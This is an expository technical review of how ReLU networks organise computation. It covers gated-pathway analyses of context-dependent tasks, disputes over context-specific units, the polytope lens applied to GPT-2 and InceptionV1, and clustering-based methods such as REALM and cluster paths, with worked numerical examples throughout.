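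None of these pathways is specific to one context. Jarvis and colleagues infer from the match between the two networks that the ReLU network has no context-specific units and has learned a structured form of mixed selectivity, in which units are active in several contexts. A unit whose weights stayed near 10⁻⁷ could have any gate without affecting that match, so the conclusion is best supported for units that contribute to the output.

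### How the pathways cancel each other's errors

The common pathway learns first. Because it is linear, it can combine an item's average output with a context's average output, but it can't represent output that is specific to an item in a particular context. The contextual pathways then learn the remaining error, called the residual.

In the equations of Jarvis and colleagues, the contextual pathways receive only the item code, because the residual is uncorrelated with the context cue. A contextual pathway therefore gives the same output for an item in both contexts where it is on, although the task requires different outputs. It also connects to all the output blocks, including the one for the context where it is off.

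A small example with invented numbers shows how the sum can still be right. Suppose there are two items, three contexts and one property per context. Item 1 should have the value 6 for the current context's property and 0 for the other two. Item 2 should have 0 for all three.

In context 1, the best linear output for item 1 is its average over contexts, (2, 2, 2), plus the average for context 1, (3, 0, 0), minus the overall average, (1, 1, 1). This gives (4, 1, 1). The target is (6, 0, 0), so the residual is (2, −1, −1). In the same way, the residuals in contexts 2 and 3 are (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Two contextual pathways are on in each context, and their outputs have to add up to its residual. Solving these equations gives the following contributions for item 1:

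| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | (4, 1, 1) | (1, 4, 1) | (1, 1, 4) |
| On in 1 and 2 | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, −2) | off |
| On in 1 and 3 | (1, −2, 1) | off | (1, −2, 1) |
| On in 2 and 3 | off | (−2, 1, 1) | (−2, 1, 1) |
| Sum | (6, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 6) |

In context 1, the second property should be 0. The pathway for contexts 1 and 2 and the common pathway each add 1 to it, and the pathway for contexts 1 and 3 cancels both by adding −2. The two contextual pathways switch roles for the third property, where the pathway for contexts 1 and 3 adds 1 and the pathway for contexts 1 and 2 adds −2. For item 2, the contextual pathways have the same outputs with the signs reversed, and all the sums are zero.

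Removing the pathway for contexts 1 and 2 would change the output for item 1 to (5, −1, 2) in context 1 and (−1, 5, 2) in context 2, but would not affect context 3. The largest error would be in the third property, which belongs to context 3, where the pathway is never active. Someone who inferred the pathway's function from the contexts in which it is active would wrongly expect the largest error in the properties belonging to contexts 1 and 2.

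The choice of measure also matters. If any value above 3 counted as "present", the network would still classify every property of item 1 correctly after the removal, although its outputs would be wrong. A researcher who measured only accuracy could conclude that the pathway did nothing.

How the pathways divide the output also depends on the order in which they learn. Adding (1, 1, 1) to each contextual pathway's output for item 1 and subtracting (2, 2, 2) from the common pathway's would leave every sum in the table unchanged. The numbers above follow only if the common pathway converges first, as Jarvis and colleagues assume in their derivation.

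### Why these gates and not others

According to Proposition 4.2 of Jarvis and colleagues, this is the only set of gates, up to symmetries such as reordering the units, that reproduces the ReLU network's loss throughout training, and every other set available to the ReLU network learns more slowly. Their argument combines proofs with a simulation.

The proofs concern the largest singular value of a pathway's input–output correlation, which sets the speed of its fastest mode. Removing input coordinates or outputs from a pathway's effective dataset can't increase this value. Removing examples can't increase it either if all inputs and targets are non-negative, because each example then adds only non-negative numbers to the correlation. The common pathway uses every coordinate, output and example, so no other pathway can learn faster.

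This second argument doesn't apply to the contextual pathways. They learn the residual, which contains negative numbers, so another example can cancel part of the correlation.

To choose between contextual pathways, Jarvis and colleagues first use Lemma 4.1 to limit the candidates to gates that depend only on the context or are on for a single input, although the lemma overlooks some gates. They then exclude the single-input gates. The residual has no correlation with the context cue, so restricting a contextual pathway to one item has the same effect as deleting the other items' coordinates, which can't make the pathway faster.

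In one of the two remaining candidates, each contextual pathway is on in one context, and in the other, each is on in two. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both. Only the version with two contexts per pathway matched the ReLU network's loss, and it also learned faster than the other. When they trained all six contextual pathways together, the three one-context pathways stayed inactive.

The evidence for shared pathways over context-specific ones therefore comes from a simulation. It is good evidence for this task but not a proof, and Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that matching the loss is a weaker condition than matching the outputs.

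They attribute the result to learning speed. However, under their equations, shared pathways have no advantage once the common pathway has finished learning. An item's residuals then sum to zero over the three contexts. For item 1 in the illustration, the residuals in contexts 1 and 2 sum to (1, 1, −2), the negative of the residual in context 3. A pathway that is on in contexts 1 and 2 has twice as many examples as one that is on only in context 3, but its examples partly cancel, so the two pathways have the same singular values.

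The advantage probably arises earlier, while the common pathway is still learning. Before it has learned anything, the targets for item 1 in contexts 1 and 2 add up to (6, 6, 0), with a length of about 8.5, compared with 6 for a single context. Properties common to every context increase the difference further. A shared pathway would therefore be ahead by the time the residual dominates, and with equal growth rates it would keep its lead. If this is right, sharing speeds up the learning of what the contexts have in common.

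### Four and five contexts

With four contexts, the matching network has a common pathway and four contextual pathways, each active in three contexts. With five contexts, it has a common pathway and five contextual pathways, each active in four. For these runs, Jarvis and colleagues gave every context's block the same hierarchical structure, and this symmetry let them solve the learning equations completely.

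For C contexts, the strength a of one mode in a contextual pathway follows

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − ad/(C − 1)),

where s and d have the same meanings as in the equation for a single pathway. The strength settles at (C − 1)s/d. Without the other contextual pathways, it would settle at s/d. In the three-context illustration, the best output that the pathway for contexts 1 and 2 could give by itself is the average of the two residuals, (½, ½, −1). With the others present, it reaches (1, 1, −2), because they undo part of its contribution and leave more error for it to correct. The predicted loss curves and singular values agreed closely with the simulations.

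(The derivation uses the inner product between the output directions of two contextual pathways. The appendix gives this as −1/2, −1/6 and −1/12 for three, four and five contexts. The last two values appear to be slips. The symmetry of the task gives −1/3 and −1/4, and only those values lead to the equation above.)

Each contextual pathway is off in exactly one context and on in all the others, so it is on in two thirds of the contexts when there are three, three quarters when there are four, and four fifths when there are five. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the tendency to share units grows with the number of contexts. This is correct as a description of the gates, but each pathway carries information only about the context in which it is off, because its output is minus the residual for that context. With four contexts, the three pathways that are on in context 1 contribute minus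 the residuals of contexts 2, 3 and 4. Because all four residuals sum to zero, these contributions add up to the residual of context 1.

### A second hidden layer

In the networks with two hidden layers, the first layer stayed linear, and the second again had a common pathway and contextual pathways that were active in two of the three contexts.

The evidence for this arrangement is less exact. Repeated runs with one hidden layer gave the same loss curve, but when Jarvis and colleagues trained 100 ReLU networks and 100 gated networks with two hidden layers, the results varied within both groups. The pathways aligned with the data at different times in different runs, and some runs never learned exactly the best features. The common pathway typically aligned at around epoch 500, and the contextual pathways only at around epoch 12,000.

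The comparison used the run from each group that was closest to the group's average. The two curves had similar drops and plateaus, and the outputs agreed at the plateaus. This supports the idea that the gates describe typical training, but it doesn't show that a gated network reproduces any particular ReLU network throughout training, as the definition of a rectified linear network requires.

### Networks with context-specific units

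Other experiments have found many context-specific units. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 25-pixel images of a blurred spot. The networks had to output the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other, both on a scale from −2 to 2. Each network received the pixel values and two context cues, and had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and one output.

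When the initial weights were small, up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context. These units typically had a positive weight from one context cue and a negative weight from the other, which switched them off. They responded mainly to the position that mattered in their context. About 35% of the active units responded in both contexts and followed a compromise between the two rules.

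Flesch and colleagues then set the outputs of each group of units to zero. Accuracy didn't fall without the units active in both contexts, but without the context-specific units it fell to about 70%, the accuracy a single linear rule for both contexts would achieve. Removing the units for one context impaired performance only in that context.

Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, also found separate populations of units for two contexts, but only with some inputs. Their stimuli had several binary features, such as colour and size. In the low-dimensional version of the input, each feature had its own direction, while in the high-dimensional version, each dimension stood for a particular combination of all the features, including the context.

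With low-dimensional inputs, the hidden layer divided into units for one context and units for the other, even when the network learned only one classification per context. The layer usually did not divide this way with high-dimensional inputs, and depending on how many classifications the network had to learn, the contexts either used separate directions in the layer's activity or showed neither kind of separation. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, again conclude that specialised populations develop only when the input is low-dimensional.

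### What could explain the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of contexts. Jarvis and colleagues found contextual pathways that were on in all contexts but one. With two contexts, such a pathway is on in only one, so their pattern would consist of a common pathway and two context-specific ones. This resembles the mixture of units that Flesch and colleagues found. Johnston and Fusi also typically used two contexts. The context-specific units in these networks therefore don't contradict the result for three or more contexts.

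Chance may also partly explain the proportions that Flesch and colleagues report. They suggest that the initial signs of a unit's two context weights determine whether it becomes context-specific. If the signs are random and the context weights alone determine whether a unit is on, a quarter of units are on in both contexts, half in one and a quarter in neither. Two thirds of the units that are ever on are then context-specific, close to the 60% that they observed. With three contexts, the same calculation predicts that as many units are on in exactly one context as in exactly two. If only the units that are on in two contexts contribute after training, as Jarvis and colleagues conclude, training must have selected them.

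But the number of contexts can't explain why the networks of Flesch and colleagues stayed accurate without their common units. Suppose the common units had supplied the average of the two rules, (x + y)/2, where x is the horizontal position and y is the vertical position. The units for the horizontal context would then have supplied only the remainder, (x − y)/2. On the grid of 25 positions, this remainder has the wrong sign or is zero for 30% of the stimuli where x is not zero, so removing the common units should have reduced accuracy to about 70%. Since accuracy didn't fall, the context-specific units must have computed nearly the whole answer.

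The size of the initial weights may account for this difference. Flesch and colleagues used scales from 0.01 to 3, the smallest of which is 100,000 times the 10⁻⁷ used by Jarvis and colleagues. In the two-number task that Saxe and colleagues analysed, which has the same rules, the always-on pathway has a singular value of about 0.236 and each context-specific pathway has one of about 0.167. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate for small initial weights, when the always-on pathway's weights reach about 1, those of the context-specific pathways are at about 0.26 (0.01^0.29) if they started at 0.01, but only about 0.009 if they started at 10⁻⁷. Networks with larger initial weights would therefore have substantial context-specific pathways before the always-on pathway had removed the average.

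This calculation is rough because it applies a formula for ungated networks to gated pathways and replaces images with two numbers. A direct test would be to train a network on the task of Flesch and colleagues, starting from much smaller weights, and see whether removing the common units then reduced performance more.

Much larger initial weights lead to a different kind of mixed selectivity. At a scale of 3, the input weights of Flesch and colleagues' networks hardly changed during training, and the hidden units responded to random mixtures of position and context. Removing the context-specific units had about the same effect as removing the others. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes the same contrast in a review of networks with two contexts. Jarvis and colleagues' units are also mixed, but training shaped their gates, so counting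 mixed units is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

The balance between layers can matter as well as the overall size of the weights. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed a linear network with two hidden units, each treated as a pathway. A unit's learning speed depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²d²),

where λ is its squared output weight minus the sum of its squared input weights. If one unit has a much larger λ, it can finish learning before the other begins, so that only one of them does any work. They also showed that ReLU networks can specialise from suitable initial weights, contrary to an earlier finding that ReLU networks share features between units while sigmoidal networks specialise.

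This mechanism probably contributes little to the disagreement. λ is a difference between squared weights, so it is small when the weights are small. If s and d are 1, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increases k only from 2 to about 2.002. Specialisation also means something different there. One unit carries a feature while the others stay inactive, and that unit could still be on in every context.

Johnston and Fusi's results suggest that the inputs affect whether context-specific units form. Their low-dimensional inputs resemble the spots of Flesch and colleagues, which vary along only two dimensions. Jarvis and colleagues used a one-hot code, which gives each item its own dimension. That is closer to Johnston and Fusi's high-dimensional case, which seldom produced context-specific units. The comparison is imperfect because Jarvis and colleagues kept the context cue separate from the item code,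 while Johnston and Fusi's high-dimensional inputs combined context with everything else.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) offers another possible reason why the position task separates so cleanly. It proves that if a network must represent several variables with as little activity as possible, the best solution gives each variable its own units when every combination of extreme values occurs. The grid of spot positions meets this condition because it includes all four corners. The theorem is about separating variables, but each variable in this task matters in only one context, so separating the positions also largely separates the contexts.

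The outputs also differed, because the networks of Flesch and colleagues had a single output with two conflicting rules, whereas those of Jarvis and colleagues had a separate block for each context and one block that never changed. The constant block rewards a network for sharing units. None of these experiments varied the number of contexts, the input code, the outputs and the initial weights independently, so the separate effect of each remains unclear. Adding a third rule to the spots experiment, such as reporting their size, would at least remove the ambiguity of having only two contexts.

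### Separate directions without separate units

Jarvis et al. and Flesch et al. both used ReLUs, so the choice of activation function can't explain their disagreement, but it does affect whether specialised units appear in other networks. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) found in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* that the hidden layers of ReLU networks preserve more of the structure of their inputs, while those of tanh networks reflect the structure of the target outputs.

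*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) compares two activation functions in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. For one pair of tasks with no shared computation, Saha and colleagues looked for two parts of the hidden layer where removing either part impaired one task and spared the other. They scored how well the removals separated the tasks.

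Dividing the units into two groups gave a score of 0.59 with softplus, whose output is always positive, and 0.00 with tanh. When Saha and colleagues first rotated the coordinates of the tanh network's activity, so that each group consisted of directions instead of units, the score rose to 0.37. A more flexible linear change of coordinates gave 0.47. The tanh network therefore had partly separate machinery for the two tasks, spread over the same units.

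In networks with positive activations, groups of units can correspond to parts of tasks rather than whole tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that recurrent networks with only positive activations developed clusters of units for recurring operations, such as remembering an angle. Several tasks used the same cluster, and damaging a cluster impaired only particular functions.

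The distinction between units and directions also applies to the pathways that Jarvis and colleagues found. In the three-context illustration, let a, b and c be the signals in the pathways shared by contexts 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. For item 1, each signal is 1 when its pathway is on and 0 when off, so (a + b − c)/2 is 1 in context 1 and 0 in the other two. The corresponding combinations for contexts 2 and 3 are (a + c − b)/2 and (b + c − a)/2.

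These three combinations are a new set of coordinates for the same activity. Setting the first to zero would change the output for item 1 in context 1 from (6, 0, 0) to (4, 1, 1), which is the common pathway's output, and leave the other contexts unchanged. Removing any one contextual pathway would damage the output in two contexts. This network is modular at the linear level by Saha and colleagues' definition, although none of its units is specific to a context. A rotation alone couldn't separate the contexts completely, because any two contexts share one active contextual pathway and their activity patterns are not perpendicular.

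## Finding recurring subnetworks by clustering

Jarvis and colleagues could guess which gates to try because they knew how their contextual task was structured. Researchers lack such knowledge of the task for most networks, so they use clustering algorithms, which group similar items, to look for recurring subnetworks.

Gates can be arranged in a table where each row is a hidden unit's gating vector and each column is an input's activation pattern. Clustering the rows groups units that switch on and off together, while clustering the columns groups inputs that use similar active subnetworks. The number of groups can differ between the two. In the task with eight items and three contexts, the gates of the four pathways depend only on the context, so the 24 columns fall into three groups, one for each context, while the rows fall into four groups, one for each pathway.

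### Clustering units by their gating vectors

In an appendix, Jarvis and colleagues cluster the rows with k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centroids, assigns each row to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its rows, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

The method trains the ReLU network several times from small random weights and records, every 100 epochs (passes through the data), which hidden units are on for each input. Each recording is a matrix with one row for each of the H hidden units and one column for each of the N inputs. Stacking C recordings gives a matrix with C·H rows, and the algorithm treats each row as a separate unit. Recording throughout training makes it easier to detect pathways that emerge early, and using several runs reduces the influence of chance differences, such as two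 units splitting a role that a single unit fills in another run.

Each centroid has N entries, one per input, and each entry is the share of the cluster's rows that are on for that input. An entry close to 0 or 1 can serve as a gate. If a cluster mixes 60 rows that are always on with 40 that are on only in contexts 1 and 3, the centroid's entries are 1 for those contexts and 0.6 for context 2. An intermediate value like 0.6 means the cluster contains units with different gates.

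With k = 4, the centroids matched the known pathways. With k = 3, one centroid was on in all contexts but had lower values in context 2, because its cluster also included the units for contexts 1 and 3. With k = 2, one centroid was on in contexts 2 and 3, and the other resembled the common pathway.

Jarvis and colleagues found a common pathway at every k and suggest that this is because it emerges early. The geometry of the vectors could also explain it. An always-on vector differs from each contextual vector at 8 of the 24 inputs, but two contextual vectors differ from each other at 16. When k is too small, merging a contextual group with the common one therefore adds less error to the k-means fit than merging two contextual groups of similar size. A cluster with no common units can also look like a common pathway, because an equal mix of the three contextual groups has a centroid of 2/3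 for every input, which rounds to "always on". A common pathway found with too few clusters is therefore weak evidence that one exists.

To choose the number of clusters, k, Jarvis and colleagues use each set of centroids as the gates of a gated linear network and measure the mean squared error between its outputs and the ReLU network's. They find an elbow at four clusters, after which adding more hardly reduces the error. This criterion is better than cluster compactness because it measures how well the gates reproduce the ReLU network's outputs.

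The demonstration uses a network with one hidden layer and a toy task whose answer was already known. The method assumes that each unit keeps the same gates throughout training. If a unit's gates change, its rows from different times may end up in different clusters or blur a centroid. This would be a problem in the networks with two hidden layers, whose contextual pathways appeared only after the equivalent of more than a hundred recordings.

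Another weakness is that every row counts equally, whether or not the unit affects the output. Units whose weights barely grow can therefore pull a centroid away from the units that do affect the output. Weighting each row by the size of the unit's contribution would be a simple remedy. Jarvis and colleagues stress the more basic limit that the approach helps only if there are few pathways.

### Grouping inputs with the same pattern

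The simplest way to cluster the columns is to group only inputs with identical activation patterns, so one affine map covers each group. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, tried this on a task with ten true-or-false features, v₁ to v₁₀. The target was true if v₁ and v₃ were both true, or if v₂ was true and v₃ false. The other seven features were noise.

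They trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units, with a penalty on high activations. The network solved the task perfectly and used only three activation patterns. In one, every unit was off and the prediction was "false". The other two matched the two halves of the rule. In the group for "v₁ and v₃", the coefficient of v₂ was zero, and in the group for "v₂ and not v₃", the coefficient of v₁ was zero.

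Without the penalty, the network still solved the task but used eight patterns, one for each combination of the three relevant features. Both networks compute the same rule, so the number of groups depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

Picchiotti and Gori also trained a network of the same size to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. It reached 77% accuracy and again had three patterns. One covered only third-class men (4% of passengers), whom the network always predicted to die, and another only first-class women (16%), whom it always predicted to survive. Among the first-class women, greater age raised the predicted chance of survival, the opposite of its effect elsewhere. But since the network predicted that all of them would survive, the age coefficient does not explain any difference in predicted outcome between them. The remaining 80%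 of passengers shared one pattern, and the network separated survivors from victims among them using only that pattern's affine map.

Picchiotti and Gori acknowledge that larger networks may produce too many groups. In McCann's small transformer, for example, exact matching would leave many inputs in groups of their own. Larger networks therefore need a looser criterion, usually the Hamming distance between patterns.

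Some uses of the resulting groups don't require interpreting them. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a tool that proves that small changes to an input can't change its classification. The tool checks several inputs in one calculation, and it batches inputs with similar patterns because the calculation is easiest when few gates can switch near them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses the same distance to group training inputs into compact clusters and compares unfamiliar inputs with those clusters. A poor grouping would make the first tool slower and the second less accurate. By contrast, *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) treats the patterns as clues to what a network has learned, on the grounds that images of one class tend to have similar patterns.

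### The polytope lens

In 2022, Black and colleagues argued for clustering activation patterns. They proposed that a feature, the basic unit of meaning in a network, is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps.

Their argument starts from two neighbouring polytopes, whose active subnetworks differ by one unit. If no unit has unusually large weights, the two subnetworks should compute similar maps, and on average maps should differ more as the Hamming distance grows. In a network with one hidden layer, each gate adds or removes one fixed matrix, so the norm of the difference between two maps' matrices is at most the number of differing gates times the largest norm among those fixed matrices.

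The condition on the weights is essential because, with unbounded weights, the maps on two sides of a boundary can differ by any amount, as co-author Lee Sharkey pointed out in an online discussion of the paper. Hamming distance also counts all gates equally, although some can change the map much more than others. In the three-unit network, switching off the top unit replaces the map −2x₁ + 5 with the constant −1. Once the top unit is off, switching the first unit leaves the map unchanged. Both switches are a Hamming distance of 1.

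Black and colleagues looked for such groups in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using text from a large public collection. They recorded the sign of each pre-activation in one of the model's feedforward blocks as a one or a zero. These signs aren't ReLU gates, because GPT-2 uses GELU. They clustered the resulting patterns by Hamming distance using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance. Sharkey later explained that they sampled six tokens (words or pieces of words) from each 1,024-token text and used all 3,072 units of the block.

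In early layers, some clusters collected variants of a string, such as "http" and "https". Clusters in later layers were more often based on meaning. One gathered different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that the patterns worked at all, since the patterns contain no magnitudes. But they point out that a pattern is also a list of inequalities that confines the activations to a small region, which preserves much of the information about magnitude.

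They also clustered the activation values in GPT-2 small and in the image classifier InceptionV1, where clusters corresponded to particular kinds of animal. They judged most clusters in both models to have a single meaning, but the only evidence is people's inspection of the examples in each cluster. The similar results from raw activations also suggest that the gates may have had no special role, since any representation that places similar inputs close together will yield sensible clusters.

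One of Black and colleagues' own experiments favoured directions over polytopes. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method, to extract 64 directions from the activations in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, and compared them with the clusters of patterns. The directions were largely consistent in meaning, whereas a direction that passes through many polytopes should mean different things at different points if meaning depends strongly on polytopes. Black and colleagues concluded that some features hold across all the polytopes in a layer, so the maps must be similar enough that the boundaries between them don't matter to those features.

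### Do boundaries separate classes?

A second prediction was that training would place more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1 by measuring the density of boundaries between pairs of images. They calculated the density by dividing the Hamming distance between the two images' patterns by the straight-line distance between their activation vectors.

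The density was lower for pairs from the same class (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). Chance is an implausible explanation for this difference, but Black and colleagues describe the effect as small. An untrained network did not show the same difference. In the trained network, the difference grew towards the output. The researchers had expected this because early layers respond to lines and curves, which reveal little about an image's class.

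However, dividing by distance may not fully remove its influence. Suppose two activation vectors have the same length and the boundaries pass through the origin in random directions. The expected number of boundaries between the vectors is then proportional to the angle between them, but the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle, so the density is about 6% higher at 90 degrees than at 60 degrees. If images of different classes have activation vectors at wider angles, some of the excess would appear even with randomly placed boundaries.

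The untrained network is a good control for this only if its activation vectors are also further apart for different classes than for the same class. Training usually increases that separation, particularly in later layers, which might also explain why the difference grows there. Comparing only pairs of activation vectors that are equally far apart would show how much of the difference remains.

### Scaling an activation vector

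The third prediction was about scaling an activation vector, which had changed the cougar's predicted class to "cheetah". Black and colleagues expected the predicted class to change where the scaled vector crossed many polytope boundaries. The polytopes could then be used to identify the range over which a direction keeps its meaning.

They did find a dense shell of boundaries, but it lay about halfway between the origin and the original vector. The shell also appeared along random directions, but not in untrained networks. As they scaled a vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed repeatedly. They concluded that dense boundaries mark at most the inner limit of that range.

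In the three-unit network, the class can change without the input crossing a region boundary. Here the sign of the output determines the class, and the input (1, 4) is multiplied by a number c. As c increases, the second unit switches on at c = 0.8 and the top unit switches off at c = 3. Between these values no gate changes and the output is −2c + 5, so the class changes at c = 2.5, inside a region.

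The cause is the constant term of the affine map. Scaling the input multiplies the linear part but leaves the constant at 5, so their relative sizes change. Black and colleagues had expected directions to keep their meaning under scaling within a polytope, but this is guaranteed only if the map has no constant term. They explain the class changes in a similar way, suggesting that large vectors can move a long way even where the network's map changes little.

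### Directions or polytopes?

Readers of the paper questioned whether polytopes were needed. One objection concerned LayerNorm, which rescales a transformer's residual stream each time a block reads from it. Rescaling leaves a vector's direction unchanged but can move the vector into another polytope. The scaling factor depends on everything the vector represents, so a network could hardly control it for one feature. Training should therefore favour features that depend only on direction.

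Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable but replied that the two views are compatible. If every boundary passes through the origin, each polytope is an infinite cone, so choosing a polytope means choosing a set of directions. He added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere.

An explanation in terms of directions can also include the nonlinearity, so that reply does not settle the question in favour of polytopes. Researchers can identify meaningful directions before and after an activation function and then explain how the function turns one set into the other. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even an untrained one, so their existence doesn't show that they are the right units. They would have to lead to better predictions than directions do.

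Another reader asked how clusters could help break a network's behaviour into reusable parts. For example, a photograph of a duck on a sunny day combines two features. The goal is to find the part of the pattern that represents sunshine and apply it to other photographs, but a cluster of similar photographs contains both features at once.

Sharkey accepted that clustering does not decompose anything. He suggested instead looking for directions in the space of activation patterns, each describing a set of gates that tend to change together. If different directions involved different units, one could understand a pattern by adding up its directions, but he expected that the directions would usually interact.

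The contextual network supports that expectation. Three combinations of its pathways each pick out one context. These combinations are directions in the space of patterns, but they all use the same gates with different signs, so a method that looked for directions with no units in common would miss all three.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the polytope lens's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It replaces directions that are valid everywhere with ones that are valid only locally, and it had not produced a description of features that one could understand independently of each other.

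### Merging regions into regimes

*REALM* uses the clusters more narrowly, to divide a prediction problem into parts that are simple enough for linear models.

The method starts by training a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a deep network, the teacher. The student has a single wide hidden layer, so it has shorter patterns and far fewer regions. (For images, it also has convolutional layers that extract features first, and the later steps use those features instead of pixels.) REALM then clusters the student's activation patterns into K groups, called regimes. The distance between a pattern s and a centroid μ is

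D = (1/n) · Σ wⱼ · (sⱼ − μⱼ)²,

where n is the number of hidden units. The weight wⱼ is 1 for an inactive unit and a larger constant for an active one, so a mismatch counts for more when the input has the unit on. An input can belong partly to several regimes, but the method sharpens the assignment until most inputs belong almost entirely to one.

Finally, REALM fits one linear model per regime and a linear classifier, the explanatory gate, that predicts an input's regime from its features. A user can read the regime model's coefficients to see how the features affect a prediction, and the gate's coefficients to see why the input is in that regime.

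The table shows how much the merging reduces performance on three tabular datasets. The first two rows give the error in predicting hourly bicycle rentals and Californian house prices, where lower is better. The third gives the AUC for classifying forest types from maps, which measures how well a model ranks the right examples above the wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. The last column shows what share of the student's advantage over a single linear model REALM retains.

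| Dataset | Single linear model | REALM | Student | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing (error) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 54% |
| California Housing (error) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 73% |
| Covertype (AUC) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 48% |

The student is almost as good as the teacher on all three, so most of the loss occurs when linear models replace the student's regions. The best share, 73%, required 150 regimes for a dataset with eight features. Each prediction is still easy to read, but 150 linear models are a long description of the housing market.

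Adding regimes helped on some datasets but not on others. Accuracy on California Housing and Covertype improved steadily as K rose from 5 to 200, but error on Bike Sharing was lowest at K = 10, and AUC on CIFAR-10 fell as K increased. With more regimes, each linear model has fewer examples to learn from. Assignments also become less stable, according to an idealised analysis in *REALM*. To guarantee that random noise is unlikely to move an input to another regime, the input's margin over the nearest competing regime must exceed a bound proportional to √(2 ln(K − 1)), which nearly doubles as K goes from 5 to 150.

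As a check, *REALM* replaces each linear model with a constant, such as the average target in the regime. Performance fell on all six datasets tested, three of them image datasets, so the linear models contribute a substantial part of the predictions beyond what the regimes alone explain. The test doesn't show that activation patterns are the best basis for the regimes. Testing that would require clustering something else, such as the raw inputs, while keeping the rest of the method the same.

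Two older methods, which cluster the continuous activations of a deep network, offer a closer comparison. REALM did better than both, but they are weak baselines here. On Bike Sharing, their final interpretable versions had errors of 263 and 823, both higher than the error of a single linear model.

Another experiment in *REALM* suggests that the exact regimes may not matter much for prediction. In this variant, the explanatory gate assigns the inputs, and the linear models are then refitted. The largest loss was 1.6%, on photographs of flowers. Performance on California Housing improved slightly, even though the gate reproduced the pattern-based assignments poorly there (AUC 0.738) and so probably assigned many inputs differently from the student's patterns.

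Another limitation is that training matches the student's outputs to those of the teacher, the network REALM is meant to explain, but doesn't match their activation regions. The regimes may therefore be a useful way to divide up the teacher's behaviour, but they don't show which of its units work together.

### Cluster paths

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) apply k-means separately to each chosen layer of the original network, clustering the activation values rather than the gates. Each input gets the number of its nearest centroid in each layer, and the sequence of numbers is its cluster path. An input with the path 2→5→1 is in cluster 2 in the first chosen layer, cluster 5 in the second and cluster 1 in the third. Unlike the paths through single units described earlier, a cluster path does not specify any connections.

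Their first test used a network with a known flaw. They trained it to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a red patch to most cat pictures and a blue one to most dog pictures. The network was 96.5% accurate on similar pictures, but only 54% accurate when the colours were random. Clustering four layers gave three main paths:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
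| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

On the third path, which contained images without a red or blue patch, cats and dogs ended up in the same clusters in every layer examined, so the network seems to have learned little about the animals themselves. Changing the patches also changed the predictions, which supports this interpretation. But Kroeger and Bindschaedler had planted the cue and knew to look for it. In an ordinary dataset, a path might group images by several properties at once, and someone would have to vary each property to find out which one the network used.

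They next measured how well paths predict the output of a network that classifies the hair in celebrity photographs into five types. They trained a random forest (a standard statistical classifier) to predict the network's decisions from the paths. With five clusters in the final layer, its predictions agreed with the network's 81% of the time using the full path, 78% using only the intermediate layers, and 71% using only the final layer. Agreement for the full path rose to about 90% with 15 clusters in the final layer, then levelled off as more were added.

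The 78% is the most informative of these figures. The final layer's activations directly determine the decision, so finer clusters there are bound to improve agreement but show little about how the network reached its decision.

Small changes to an image often altered its path without altering the prediction. Shifting the photographs by up to 5% of their size reduced the agreement between old and new paths to 80.6%, while the reported accuracy was 91.1%. Rotating them by up to 10 degrees had less effect, with 91.6% and 96.3%. (These accuracies start from 100% for unchanged images, although the classifier is only about 87% accurate on test images. They therefore appear to measure how many predictions stayed the same.)

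Kroeger and Bindschaedler regard a changed path as an early warning that the network's internal processing has drifted. A path can also change because of the clustering itself, since an input near the border between two clusters may switch after a negligible change in its activations. They recognise this loss of information as a limitation of the method. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether inputs whose paths changed were more likely to be misclassified after a further disturbance.

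In a large vision transformer, clustering four layers allowed 800,000 paths, of which 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images, and the other 53% were spread over more than 27,000 paths. Cluster paths still recur far more often than exact activation patterns do in large networks. A language model compared sets of images and gave the clusters labels such as "Cool blue hues". These labels describe what the images in a cluster have in common, which may not be what the transformer responds to.

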